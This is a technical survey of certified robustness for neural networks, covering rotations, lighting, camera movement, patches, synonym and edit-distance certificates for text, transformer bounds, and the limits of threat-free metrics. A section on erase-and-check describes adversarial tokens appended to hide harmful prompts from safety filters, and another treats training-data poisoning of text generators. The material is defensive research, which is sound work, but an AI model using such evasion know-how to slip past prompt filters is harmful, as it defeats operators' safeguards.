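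Trained networks show a real but smaller trade-off. *RAMP* (2024) finds that adversarial training trades off robustness among l1, l2 and l-infinity, and that every defence loses clean accuracy. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several expert networks, kept only 18.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when each image had to withstand attacks in all three norms, compared with about 15% to 16% for the two earlier methods tested alongside it.

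Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments used l-infinity changes of 4/255 and l1 changes of 2000/255. Separate networks kept 71.0% accuracy against the l-infinity attack and 66.2% against the l1 attack, so a single network could at best have withstood both on 66.2% of images. The best single network withstood both on 61.1%. Its average accuracy over the two attacks was 64.1%, so it withstood exactly one attack on only about 6% of images, and either both or neither on the rest.

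## Certificates for rotations, lighting and other image changes

Certificates in several norms still do not cover most of the changes that cameras produce. If a handwritten 1 is a white bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. People would hardly notice, but the change has size 1 in l-infinity, √40 (about 6.3) in l2, and 40 in l1. Croce and Hein's MNIST certificates used radii of only 0.1 in l-infinity and 1 in l1.

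A larger ball does not solve the problem. Erasing the bar turns 40 white pixels black, and this change is the same size as the shift in all three norms. Any lp ball around the original that contains the shifted 1 therefore also contains a blank image, and a useful classifier shouldn't give the two images the same label.

### Describing the change with a few numbers

The usual way round this is to describe the change with a few parameters, such as an angle, and prove robustness over a range of them. If T(x, κ) is the image that results from applying the parameters κ to x, the certificate states that

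for all κ in the range: F(T(x, κ)) = F(x).

A program can check every whole-pixel shift of up to four pixels horizontally and vertically by running the network on all 81 shifted images. It can't check every rotated image this way, because angles vary continuously. A rotated pixel also usually falls between four pixels of the original image, and its brightness is a blend of theirs that varies nonlinearly with the angle.

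Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, convert these curves into a form that an ordinary verifier accepts. Their program, DeepG, finds one straight line below each pixel's curve and another above it. For one pixel of an MNIST digit, rotated by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees (0.785 radians), it finds the lower line as follows:

1. Rotate the image by five random angles from 0.1 to 0.7 radians. The pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44.
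2. Fit the line that stays below all five points with the smallest average gap. This is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. Bound how far the curve could dip below the line between those points. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap can change, so checking enough angles gives a bound for all of them. Here it is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
4. Lower the line by 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the curve at every angle in the range.

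The verifier carries these lines through the network by linear relaxation. All the pixels depend on the same angle, so the lines, unlike intervals, record which pixel values occur together. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction on MNIST, intervals certified none of the correctly classified images and DeepG certified 77.0%. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, intervals certified 7.1% and DeepG certified 87.8%.

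The largest network that Balunović and colleagues tried was a ResNet-18 with 558,000 neurons. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG certified 82.2% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, taking about 28 minutes per image. The network classified only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, so its certified accuracy was about 33%. A smaller, adversarially trained network with 312,000 neurons had a certified accuracy of about 76%.

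### Splitting the range

A verifier can easily split the range of a single angle into smaller pieces, which it can't usefully do with the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Noémie Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) redesigned DeepG's calculations so that a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once. Their program, Super-DeepG, certified 86% of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees when it split the range into 6-degree pieces. With 1-degree pieces it certified 98%, which was every image the network classified correctly. This took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG on an ordinary processor.

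*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses several lines for each bound, which follow the curve more closely. With 6-degree pieces, this method certified 91% of the MNIST images. But it needs a mixed-integer solver, which scales poorly to large networks, and Super-DeepG did better simply by using smaller pieces.

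On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG split rotations of up to 5 degrees into 500 pieces and certified 18% of 100 images. The network, from the verification competition, classified 59% of them correctly and had no special training for rotations. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) had introduced the first training method that rewards deterministic proofs of this kind. A TinyImageNet network trained that way had a certified accuracy of 13% for the same rotations, but its clean accuracy was only 26%.

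### Does robustness to pixel noise help?

Balunović and colleagues also tested whether training against l-infinity changes protects a network against shifts. They trained the same MNIST network in several ways, each time reaching about 99% clean accuracy, and considered shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. The attack tried 100 random shifts per image.

| Training | Attack succeeded | Certified by DeepG |
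|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| On randomly shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Both together | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Adversarial training alone gave little protection against shifts. Adding it to training on shifted images raised the certified share by 30 percentage points, although attacks already rarely succeeded. Robustness in l-infinity thus helped with the proof much more than with the shifts themselves, probably because the verifier allows each pixel to lie anywhere between its two lines, and a network that tolerates pixel noise also tolerates this slack.

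### Smoothing over transformations

Randomized smoothing can also use the majority answer over randomly transformed copies of an image instead of noisy ones. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) does this for brightness, blur and several other transformations. Changing the brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, and two such changes in a row are equivalent to a single change. The smoothing proof can therefore work with b instead of the whole image. If the random brightness changes have standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the same answer, the certificate covers every brightness change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, that is 0.47, nearly half the range from black to white.

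Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 0.4 moves it an l2 distance of 155, while ordinary smoothing certifies radii of up to about 3. The brightness certificate can cover a change this large because it applies to only one direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The best noise depends on the transformation. Blurring an image twice adds the squared radii of the two blurs, which are never negative, so the noise never needs to take negative values. Li, Rimanic and colleagues found that exponentially distributed noise gives larger certificates for blur. When 99% of copies agree, exponential noise certifies a range of 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for normal noise.

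Rotations require another approach because rotating an image blends its pixels, so rotating it by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same image as rotating it by 30 degrees once. TSS therefore rotates the image to many angles (556 in a CIFAR-10 example) and uses ordinary smoothing to certify an l2 ball around each result. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to prove that the image at every angle in between falls inside one of these balls.

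The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly before any attack. As with ordinary smoothing, the certificates hold with high probability.

| Change | Certified accuracy | TSS under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
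| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% and an l2 change of 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |

The benefit varies greatly between types of image change. For brightness, the certified accuracy is almost equal to the accuracy under attack and far above that of the undefended network. For scaling, the undefended network withstood the attack on more images than the certified one did. A stronger attack might lower the undefended network's 49.8% accuracy, but the guarantee still clearly comes with some loss of accuracy under attack.

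The bottom row covers three kinds of change at once, and its result is less than four points lower than for rotation alone. The l2 allowance is small, equivalent to changing one colour value by about 13 levels. Without such an allowance, a rotation certificate covers only exact rotations, not rotated images with faint noise added.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a stored picture is not the same as turning the camera that took it. When a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre shows what was previously at distance

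f × tan(arctan(a/f) + ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, turning the camera by 1 degree moves the picture by 1.7 pixels at the centre but 2.2 pixels at a = 50. No simple shift or rotation of the picture can reproduce this.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives such formulas for all six ways a camera can move (three shifts and three rotations). The formulas require a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway, unless the camera only rotates in place. Much like DeepG, the method then samples the movement, fits lines to each pixel's values, and moves the lines until they are valid everywhere. An exact verifier then checks the network against those lines.

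On MNIST, they certified 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. For networks that recognise traffic signs, they certified no image for any of the six movements, with ranges of 5 degrees or 1 metre. Many of those runs timed out, and the lines also allow some images that no camera movement would produce, so the traffic sign results don't prove that every sign has an adversarial viewpoint.

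Durand and colleagues also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether a runway is visible. The network had not been trained for robustness, and they certified only 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

Even these proofs depend on details of the image model. Turning a camera brings new parts of the scene into view, and the program has to fill them in with pixels that a real camera wouldn't show. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they used a mirror image of the picture's edge.

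When a scene is not flat, the verifier needs a description of its shape. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues developed smoothing methods for camera movement that get this shape from a point cloud, a list of measured positions on the scene's surfaces. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends work on camera movement from image labels to the actions a robot takes in response to camera images.

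In the MetaRoom benchmark, verifiers try to prove that networks with four or six layers keep their answers when the camera moves within a very narrow range. Ladner and colleagues give radii such as 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. With a focal length of 100 pixels, moving the camera sideways by 0.00001 metres shifts an object one metre away by a thousandth of a pixel. Covering 10 centimetres in one direction would take 5,000 such proofs, and covering a square of that width would take 25 million. The benchmark sets these radii in advance, so they don't measure how far the camera could move before the networks' answers change.

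### Learning the perturbation set from examples

Fog, snow and changes in room lighting have no simple formula, so Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use examples to train a generator. This is a network g(x, z) that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered version of x. The perturbation set contains every g(x, z) where z has l2 length at most ε. Smoothing over z then gives a certified radius in z rather than in pixels.

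In 2022, Haoze Wu and colleagues joined a generator to the classifier and passed the combined network to a verifier. This gives a deterministic proof, but the verifier has to bound the generator's layers as well as the classifier's.

Both kinds of proof cover only the images that the generator can produce. If the closest generated image to a real foggy photograph is at an l2 distance of 0.5, the certificate doesn't cover the photograph unless the classifier is also certified for l2 changes of 0.5 around that generated image. A poor generator can make certification easier. If g ignores z and always returns the original image, certification succeeds for every ε.

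The quality of the generator therefore matters as much as the proof. Wong and Kolter define criteria for how well a set fits real altered images, and prove that their type of generator satisfies them under certain conditions. A developer still has to measure the fit on new examples, and a good fit to foggy daytime photographs doesn't show that the set covers fog at night.

### Certified perceptual distances

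A perceptual distance is meant to measure how different two images look to people. The usual method passes both images through a neural network and compares the resulting features, so a one-pixel shift can count as small. However, an attacker may be able to change these features with faint noise, as with any other network.

LipSim, which Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by using layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose the metric decides which of two images looks more like a third by comparing straight-line distances between their features. Changing the third image by an l2 distance of r can change each feature distance by at most r, so the difference between the two distances can change by at most 2r. If one image is closer by more than 2r, the decision is certified.

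This is an l2 certificate for the metric's output. It doesn't prove that people would agree with the metric, which only comparisons with human judgements can test. Whether similarity can be defined formally is a separate question. The certificate also doesn't cover a classifier on every image within some perceptual distance, which would require a proof about a much more complicated set than an l2 ball.

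### Patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can give the pixels under it any value but can't change the rest of the image. If the sticker's position is known, a verifier can take this perturbation set as input directly, whereas rotations require DeepG (*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2020). But a 5-by-5 patch can occupy 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and each would need its own proof.

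Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi avoided this in 2020 by having a network classify narrow strips of the image separately, with each strip counting as one vote. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 strips of four adjacent columns if strips can wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to a rival, so the patch can reduce the winner's lead by at most 16. A result of 25 votes to 7 is therefore certified against any 5-by-5 patch in any position. Levine and Feizi reported a certified accuracy of about 58% for such patches, with a clean accuracy of about 84%.

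The certificate holds for any patch up to a set size, whatever its colours or pattern. For physical attacks in general, *Beyond ℓp*, an online guide to verification, finds no standard method that also accounts for camera optics, lighting and viewing angle.

The final table compares the largest networks among these results. The percentages are certified accuracies, except those for the runway classifier, which are the percentages of test images certified.

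| Perturbation set | Method | Largest network | Proven range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | DeepG | ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 558,000 neurons | ±2° on about 33% |
| Rotation | Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet network from the competition | ±5° on 18% |
| Rotation | TSS, with high probability | ImageNet classifier | ±30° on 30.4% |
| Brightness | TSS, with high probability | ImageNet classifier | ±40% on 70.0% |
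| Camera movement, flat scene | Lines fitted to each pixel, then exact verification | Runway classifier | 10 cm on 16%, 1° on 1% |
| Patch in any position | Vote over strips | CIFAR-10 classifier | 5 by 5 pixels on about 58% |

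## Certificates for text classifiers and language models

A pixel can change by a small amount, but a word can only stay the same or become a different word. The lp balls used for images therefore don't describe what an attacker can do to a text. Researchers use other perturbation sets instead:

- every text that results from swapping words for synonyms on fixed lists
- every text within a certain edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two texts
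- a region of embedding space, where an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word or sentence inside a model.

### Swapping words for synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word in a text a fixed list of replacements and let the attacker swap any number of words at once. They based the lists on an earlier attack, which allowed up to eight similar words in each position and ruled out swaps that made the text much less plausible. That attack recomputed its lists after every swap, so one swap could permit or forbid others, making it hard to determine which texts were reachable. Fixing the lists in advance defines a set of texts that a proof can cover.

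Suppose a classifier gives each word in a review two numbers, totals the first numbers and the second numbers separately, and answers "positive" if the first total is larger. For the review "great film, fine acting", the totals are 1.7 and 0.6. The table shows the allowed words.

| Allowed words and their numbers | Smallest first number | Largest second number |
|---|---|---|
| great (0.9, 0.2), superb (1.0, 0.3), good (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
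| film (0.1, 0.1), movie (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| fine (0.5, 0.2), decent (0.4, 0.2), solid (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| acting (0.2, 0.1), performances (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.0 |

These lists allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 reviews. Twenty words with three choices each would allow 3.5 billion, and the IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Interval bounds avoid listing the variants by drawing the smallest box around the vectors allowed in each position and passing the boxes through the network. An extra word adds only one row to this calculation, even though it multiplies the number of variants. In the example, the first total is at least 1.3 and the second is at most 1.0, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the network classifies all 36 reviews as positive.

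The true lowest margin is 0.6, for "good movie, decent performances". The interval bound is lower because the first box contains the vector (0.6, 0.3), which combines the first number of "good" with the second number of "superb" and is not the vector of any word. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses the convex hull of each word's synonyms instead of a box, which would give exactly 0.6 here. Jia and colleagues kept the boxes but trained the word vectors so that the synonyms filled the boxes better.

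In one experiment on IMDB reviews, certified training reached 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly altered reviews. A separate 2019 paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, covers changes to single characters as well as synonyms.

These were small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) finds that the intervals become too loose to certify anything on BERT, a much deeper language model. It uses a form of smoothing instead and reports certified robustness of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. An earlier method, SAFER, takes a vote over copies of the text with randomly chosen synonyms. It works with any classifier, but the 2022 paper finds it gains robustness only by cutting clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

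### The embedding gap

Some proofs start from a region of embedding space without listing any sentences. The safeNLP benchmark, from the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues ran, uses two small networks that receive each sentence as an embedding of 30 numbers. The verifier has to show that a network's answer stays the same throughout a box of embeddings. The winning verifier found either a proof or a counterexample for every instance.

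Proofs and counterexamples about a box of embeddings don't translate directly into statements about sentences. The smallest box around two embeddings that differ in all 30 numbers has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and the two sentences are at only two of them. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's embedding falls inside the box. The proof doesn't cover the program that computes the embeddings, and that program may put a differently worded paraphrase far away.

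*NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* studies this mismatch, which researchers call the embedding gap. A larger box contains more paraphrases, but also more empty space and eventually sentences with other meanings, for which the answer should change. A developer can estimate the gap by collecting new paraphrases and counting how many fall inside the proven region, but cannot infer it from the number of proofs.

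### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers combine information from different words through attention. For each word, the network scores every word it can attend to, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the words' values. Two of these steps make interval bounds loose.

Attention scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. If both factors equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between the factors and gives a range from −1 to 1.

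The second difficulty is the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With two words whose scores each lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.54 to 1.46, because it bounds each weight separately even though one must fall when the other rises. Each later layer multiplies quantities that already have loose bounds.

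Much recent work tightens one of these steps. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose adjustable linear bounds for the products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also focuses on the products, because an earlier linear bound may be too loose for real models. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes exact softmax bounds for given score intervals, although those intervals can still be loose. Memory is also a limit, because standard programs keep all of a network's weights and bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt techniques from model training to divide them among several.

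### How far transformer proofs reach

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the vision transformers in the 2026 competition. The property is that the model's first choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) stays ahead of the other 50,256 tokens in its vocabulary when every number in the prompt's embedding changes by up to ε. The method works as follows:

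1. Compute the gradients of the 20 highest-scoring tokens' scores and use them to approximate the whole network as linear near the prompt.
2. Add an allowance for the error of this approximation and check that the first choice stays ahead of the other 19.
3. Limit how far the network's final internal state can move, and check that no other token in the vocabulary can catch up.

Each test took about 22 seconds. The table gives the results for 50 prompts at each radius.

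| ε | Certified | Attack found no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The GPT-2 figures are estimates, although Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound. The error allowances are estimated from random samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 2. As with CLEVER, the samples may miss the worst point. An attack refuted two certificates when the factor was 1.5, but no attack has refuted one since it was raised. A formula can give a guaranteed allowance instead, but on a four-layer test network this was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one. The results that need no sampling are narrower. Zhang and colleagues proved that in GPT-2's first layer, at ε = 0.001, the most-attended token stays the same for 70.2% of the attention patterns tested.

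The region is also very small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the only real prompt in the region is the original. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. This is consistent with a 98% certified rate because the certified regions contain none of those synonyms.

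Ladner and Althoff do enclose all the synonyms, but they report that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they work on one layer at a time and build each layer's input region from samples. They verify how closely a simpler, more interpretable network reproduces the layer's computation. A proof about the whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the region assumed for the next layer. At GPT-2's layer 6, the assumed region was about five times too small. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces attention with short programs in the part of GPT-2 that performs a particular task, so its proofs concern that modified part.

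Models without attention can be easier to bound. State-space models such as Mamba read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. For example, if the update is h ← 0.9h + u, and synonyms can change u by up to 0.1 at each token, the uncertainty in h approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and never exceeds it, however long the text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses this property to certify small classifiers that read a passage repeated any number of times before the document to be classified, even if the attacker chooses different synonyms in every copy. When trained for these certificates, simplified models kept more than 80% clean accuracy on one task, but Mamba models fell below 78% for two of three random seeds. The method can also cover every context made from a given set of tokens, but in the paper's tests this was informative mainly when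 the set contained a single token.

### Certificates for edit distance

Smoothing can cover insertions and deletions, which change a text's length and so don't fit a box around each word. RS-Del, which Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes each token at random with probability p, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an attacker makes r edits. Compare the original and the edited text while making the same random deletions in both.
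2. With probability at least pʳ, the deletions remove every token that the edits touched. The remaining texts are then identical and get the same answer.
3. The edits can therefore change the winning answer's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ.

If p = 0.9 and the winner has 99% of the vote, it keeps a majority after any six edits, because its share can fall by at most 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47. But the classifier receives only a tenth of the tokens on average. As with image smoothing, the program must estimate the vote share from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability.

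An edit-distance set includes every possible edit within its limit, even those that reverse the meaning. Inserting "not" into a film review is one edit, and it may change the correct label. The certificates are therefore better suited to long inputs whose correct label doesn't depend on a few tokens.

### Filters that screen prompts

Operators often place a filter in front of a language model to label each prompt as harmful or safe. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a procedure called erase-and-check, which guarantees that added tokens can't hide a harmful prompt that the filter would otherwise catch. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end:

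1. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt as received.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases the last two, and so on up to 20.
3. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

One of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the procedure flags the altered prompt too. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover all of them. The number of runs rises steeply if the added tokens can be elsewhere in the prompt, as the table shows for a received prompt of 100 tokens.

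| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens added | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | More than 10²⁰ |

Extra runs also cause false alarms, because a safe prompt passes only if the filter accepts every version. If each run independently flagged 0.5% of safe prompts by mistake, 21 runs would flag 10% of them. The real increase should be smaller, since the versions overlap and the filter's errors on them are related. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the erase length grew, especially with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. They name running time as the main limitation.

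The guarantee covers only the filter's label on harmful prompts that it recognises in their original form. A filter that flagged everything would have a perfect certified detection rate, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate. The certificate also doesn't limit what the language model writes in response to a prompt that passes. *Vertex-Softmax* likewise describes erase-and-check as a certificate for a wrapper around the model.

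Certificates for generated text exist, but they cover attackers who alter the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that divides the training data among many models and has them vote. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If 50 models split 35 to 15 on the next token, nine such changes cannot alter the choice. A different token early in a text can alter everything after it, so the paper also certifies sequences of tokens. It argues that proving a particular phrase will not appear can be more useful than proving the text stays identical, since many changes of wording are harmless.

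## Whether a robustness metric can do without a stated threat

Every certificate in the preceding sections applies to a stated perturbation set, such as an lp ball, a range of rotations, a list of synonyms or a number of added tokens. A threat-independent metric would not need a stated perturbation set.

No useful classifier is robust to every possible perturbation set. Suppose that a classifier labels an input x "cat" and another input z "dog". The set that contains only x and z is a possible perturbation set for x, and the classifier's answer changes within it. The same argument applies to any classifier that can give two different answers, so only a classifier that gives every input the same answer is robust to all sets.

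Allowing only sets in which the true label stays the same would exclude this example, but one of those sets contains every possible image of a cat. A classifier that labels x correctly and is robust to this set must label all of those images correctly. Robustness to every label-preserving set therefore amounts to labeling every possible input correctly, and measuring it would require the true label of each one.

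Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on what robustness is, and in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* they proposed a definition broad enough to cover the existing ones. An altered input counts as a failure if it belongs to a set of admissible inputs, satisfies a limit on some measure of distance from the original, and changes the classifier's behaviour in a stated way. The definition is this general because the user specifies the admissible set, the distance measure, the limit and the change in behaviour, and it yields no score until they do.

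### Regions where the answer stays the same

A metric might still compare classifiers without a stated threat, even though no useful classifier is robust to everything. For a classifier F and an input x, the region of constant prediction is

R(x) = {z : F(z) = F(x)},

which contains all inputs that get the same answer as x. It depends only on the classifier and the input, yet it settles every threat: F is locally robust at x to a perturbation set S exactly when S lies inside R(x).

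A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout a particular set of inputs, such as a ball, so it also holds for every subset. If an image has an l-infinity certificate of 8/255, no alteration that moves each colour value by at most eight levels can change the answer. This includes kinds of alteration that nobody had thought of when the verifier ran. To apply the certificate to a new kind, an evaluator only has to check that it stays within the eight-level limit.

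Comparing two classifiers is harder. A is at least as robust as B at x under every set only if A's region contains all of B's, and often neither region contains the other. Let A be the two-pixel classifier from the first section, which answers "cat" when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 is positive, and let B answer "cat" when x₁ is above 0.38. Both label the image (0.5, 0.4) "cat". Only A gives that label to (0.35, 0.3), and only B gives it to (0.5, 0.8), so which classifier is more robust depends on which of these images the attacker can produce.

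| Way of reducing the region to one number | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity distance to the boundary | 0.10 | 0.12 | B |
| l2 distance to the boundary | 0.134 | 0.12 | A |
| Share of all possible images in the region | 60% | 62% | B |
| Share of images with a second pixel below 0.5 | 72.5% | 62% | A |

Each number weights the points differently. A distance puts all the weight on the nearest point outside the region. The norm determines which point is nearest, so CLEVER also needs a norm to produce a score. A share weights all images equally, or all images of some kind. For real photographs, equal weighting would mostly count images that look like noise. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice affects the ranking just as the choice of perturbation set does.

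The conflict gets worse when the comparison covers more than one class. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and A's cat region contains B's and is larger. Then A's dog region lies inside B's and is smaller, so A is more robust on cats but less robust on dogs. The same reasoning works for any number of classes, because each classifier's regions together fill the input space. If two different classifiers agree on at least one test image of each class, neither can be at least as robust as the other on all of those images under every set.

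If only label-preserving sets are allowed, such a ranking is possible but rare, because it requires A to be right on every possible input that B gets right. If each classifier makes a mistake that the other avoids, A ranks higher under some set and B ranks higher under another.

### When the true label changes inside the set

If no set is the right one, choosing a very large set has the advantage that its certificate covers every smaller set inside it. But a large set can contain images whose true label differs from the original's, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier gets those images wrong.

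In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested how often this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and picked the result closest to the original. It then changed the original to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

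| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| Few pixels (26 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's on only 63% of them. On the 50 images altered by hand, its label matched theirs on 12%.

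The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and it is a mistake to treat the unchanged answer as correct. The theorem by Mangal and colleagues that links certified accuracy to accuracy under attack assumes that no allowed change alters the true label. At a radius of 0.4, this assumption fails for most of the digits altered by hand. A classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer within the ball for 44 of those 50 digits, so its certified accuracy on them could be at most 12%. A certified accuracy of 87% at this radius is therefore a sign of a worse classifier.

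Networks trained for robustness made this mistake more often than ordinary ones. On images that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed less often than the ordinary network. The samples are small, since only about a fifth of the program's changes at 0.3 succeeded.

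Changing the radius cannot solve the problem as long as distances in the norm don't match people's judgments of which images are alike. In the earlier example of a handwritten 1, any ball that contains the shifted digit also contains a blank image. A ball small enough to exclude the blank image also excludes the shifted digit, so the network could be robust within that ball and still misclassify the shifted digit.

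The radii in this experiment are about ten times the 8/255 that researchers usually use for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. They cite evidence that colour photographs have the same problem at somewhat smaller radii, since l-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images and some defences aim for 32/255. This evidence has much less bearing on a radius of 2/255.

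Even a very small set can contain images with more than one reasonable label, because some images are ambiguous from the start. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN. In one case, the verifier reported a violation because a network changed its answer from 0 to 6 on a digit that could pass for either. For one MNIST network and a radius of 0.03, they checked 695 counterexamples by hand and judged the network's answer acceptable in 79, or 11% (the paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts). For a CIFAR-10 network, they judged it acceptable in 35 of 615, or 6%. The usual definition of local robustness counts all of these acceptable answers as failures.

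### Limits from overlapping classes

Ambiguous images also limit certified accuracy. Suppose each image is a single pixel, and all brightness values from 0 to 1 are equally common. Below 0.45 the image always shows a cat, above 0.55 it always shows a dog, and in between, cats and dogs are equally likely. The best classifier splits the range at 0.5 and is right 95% of the time. If it must also be robust to changes of 0.05, every image between 0.45 and 0.55 fails, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%. For changes of 0.1, the limit is 80%.

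Zhang and Sun calculated such limits for real datasets in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when the same input can have different labels. In the one-pixel example, it is 5%. They prove that requiring robustness can only raise this minimum, because each image's label must also apply to its neighbours, and some of these labels conflict. For CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, they estimate that certified accuracy can't exceed 67.49%. The best result they knew of, from 2023, was 62.84%. Their estimated limit falls as the radius grows.

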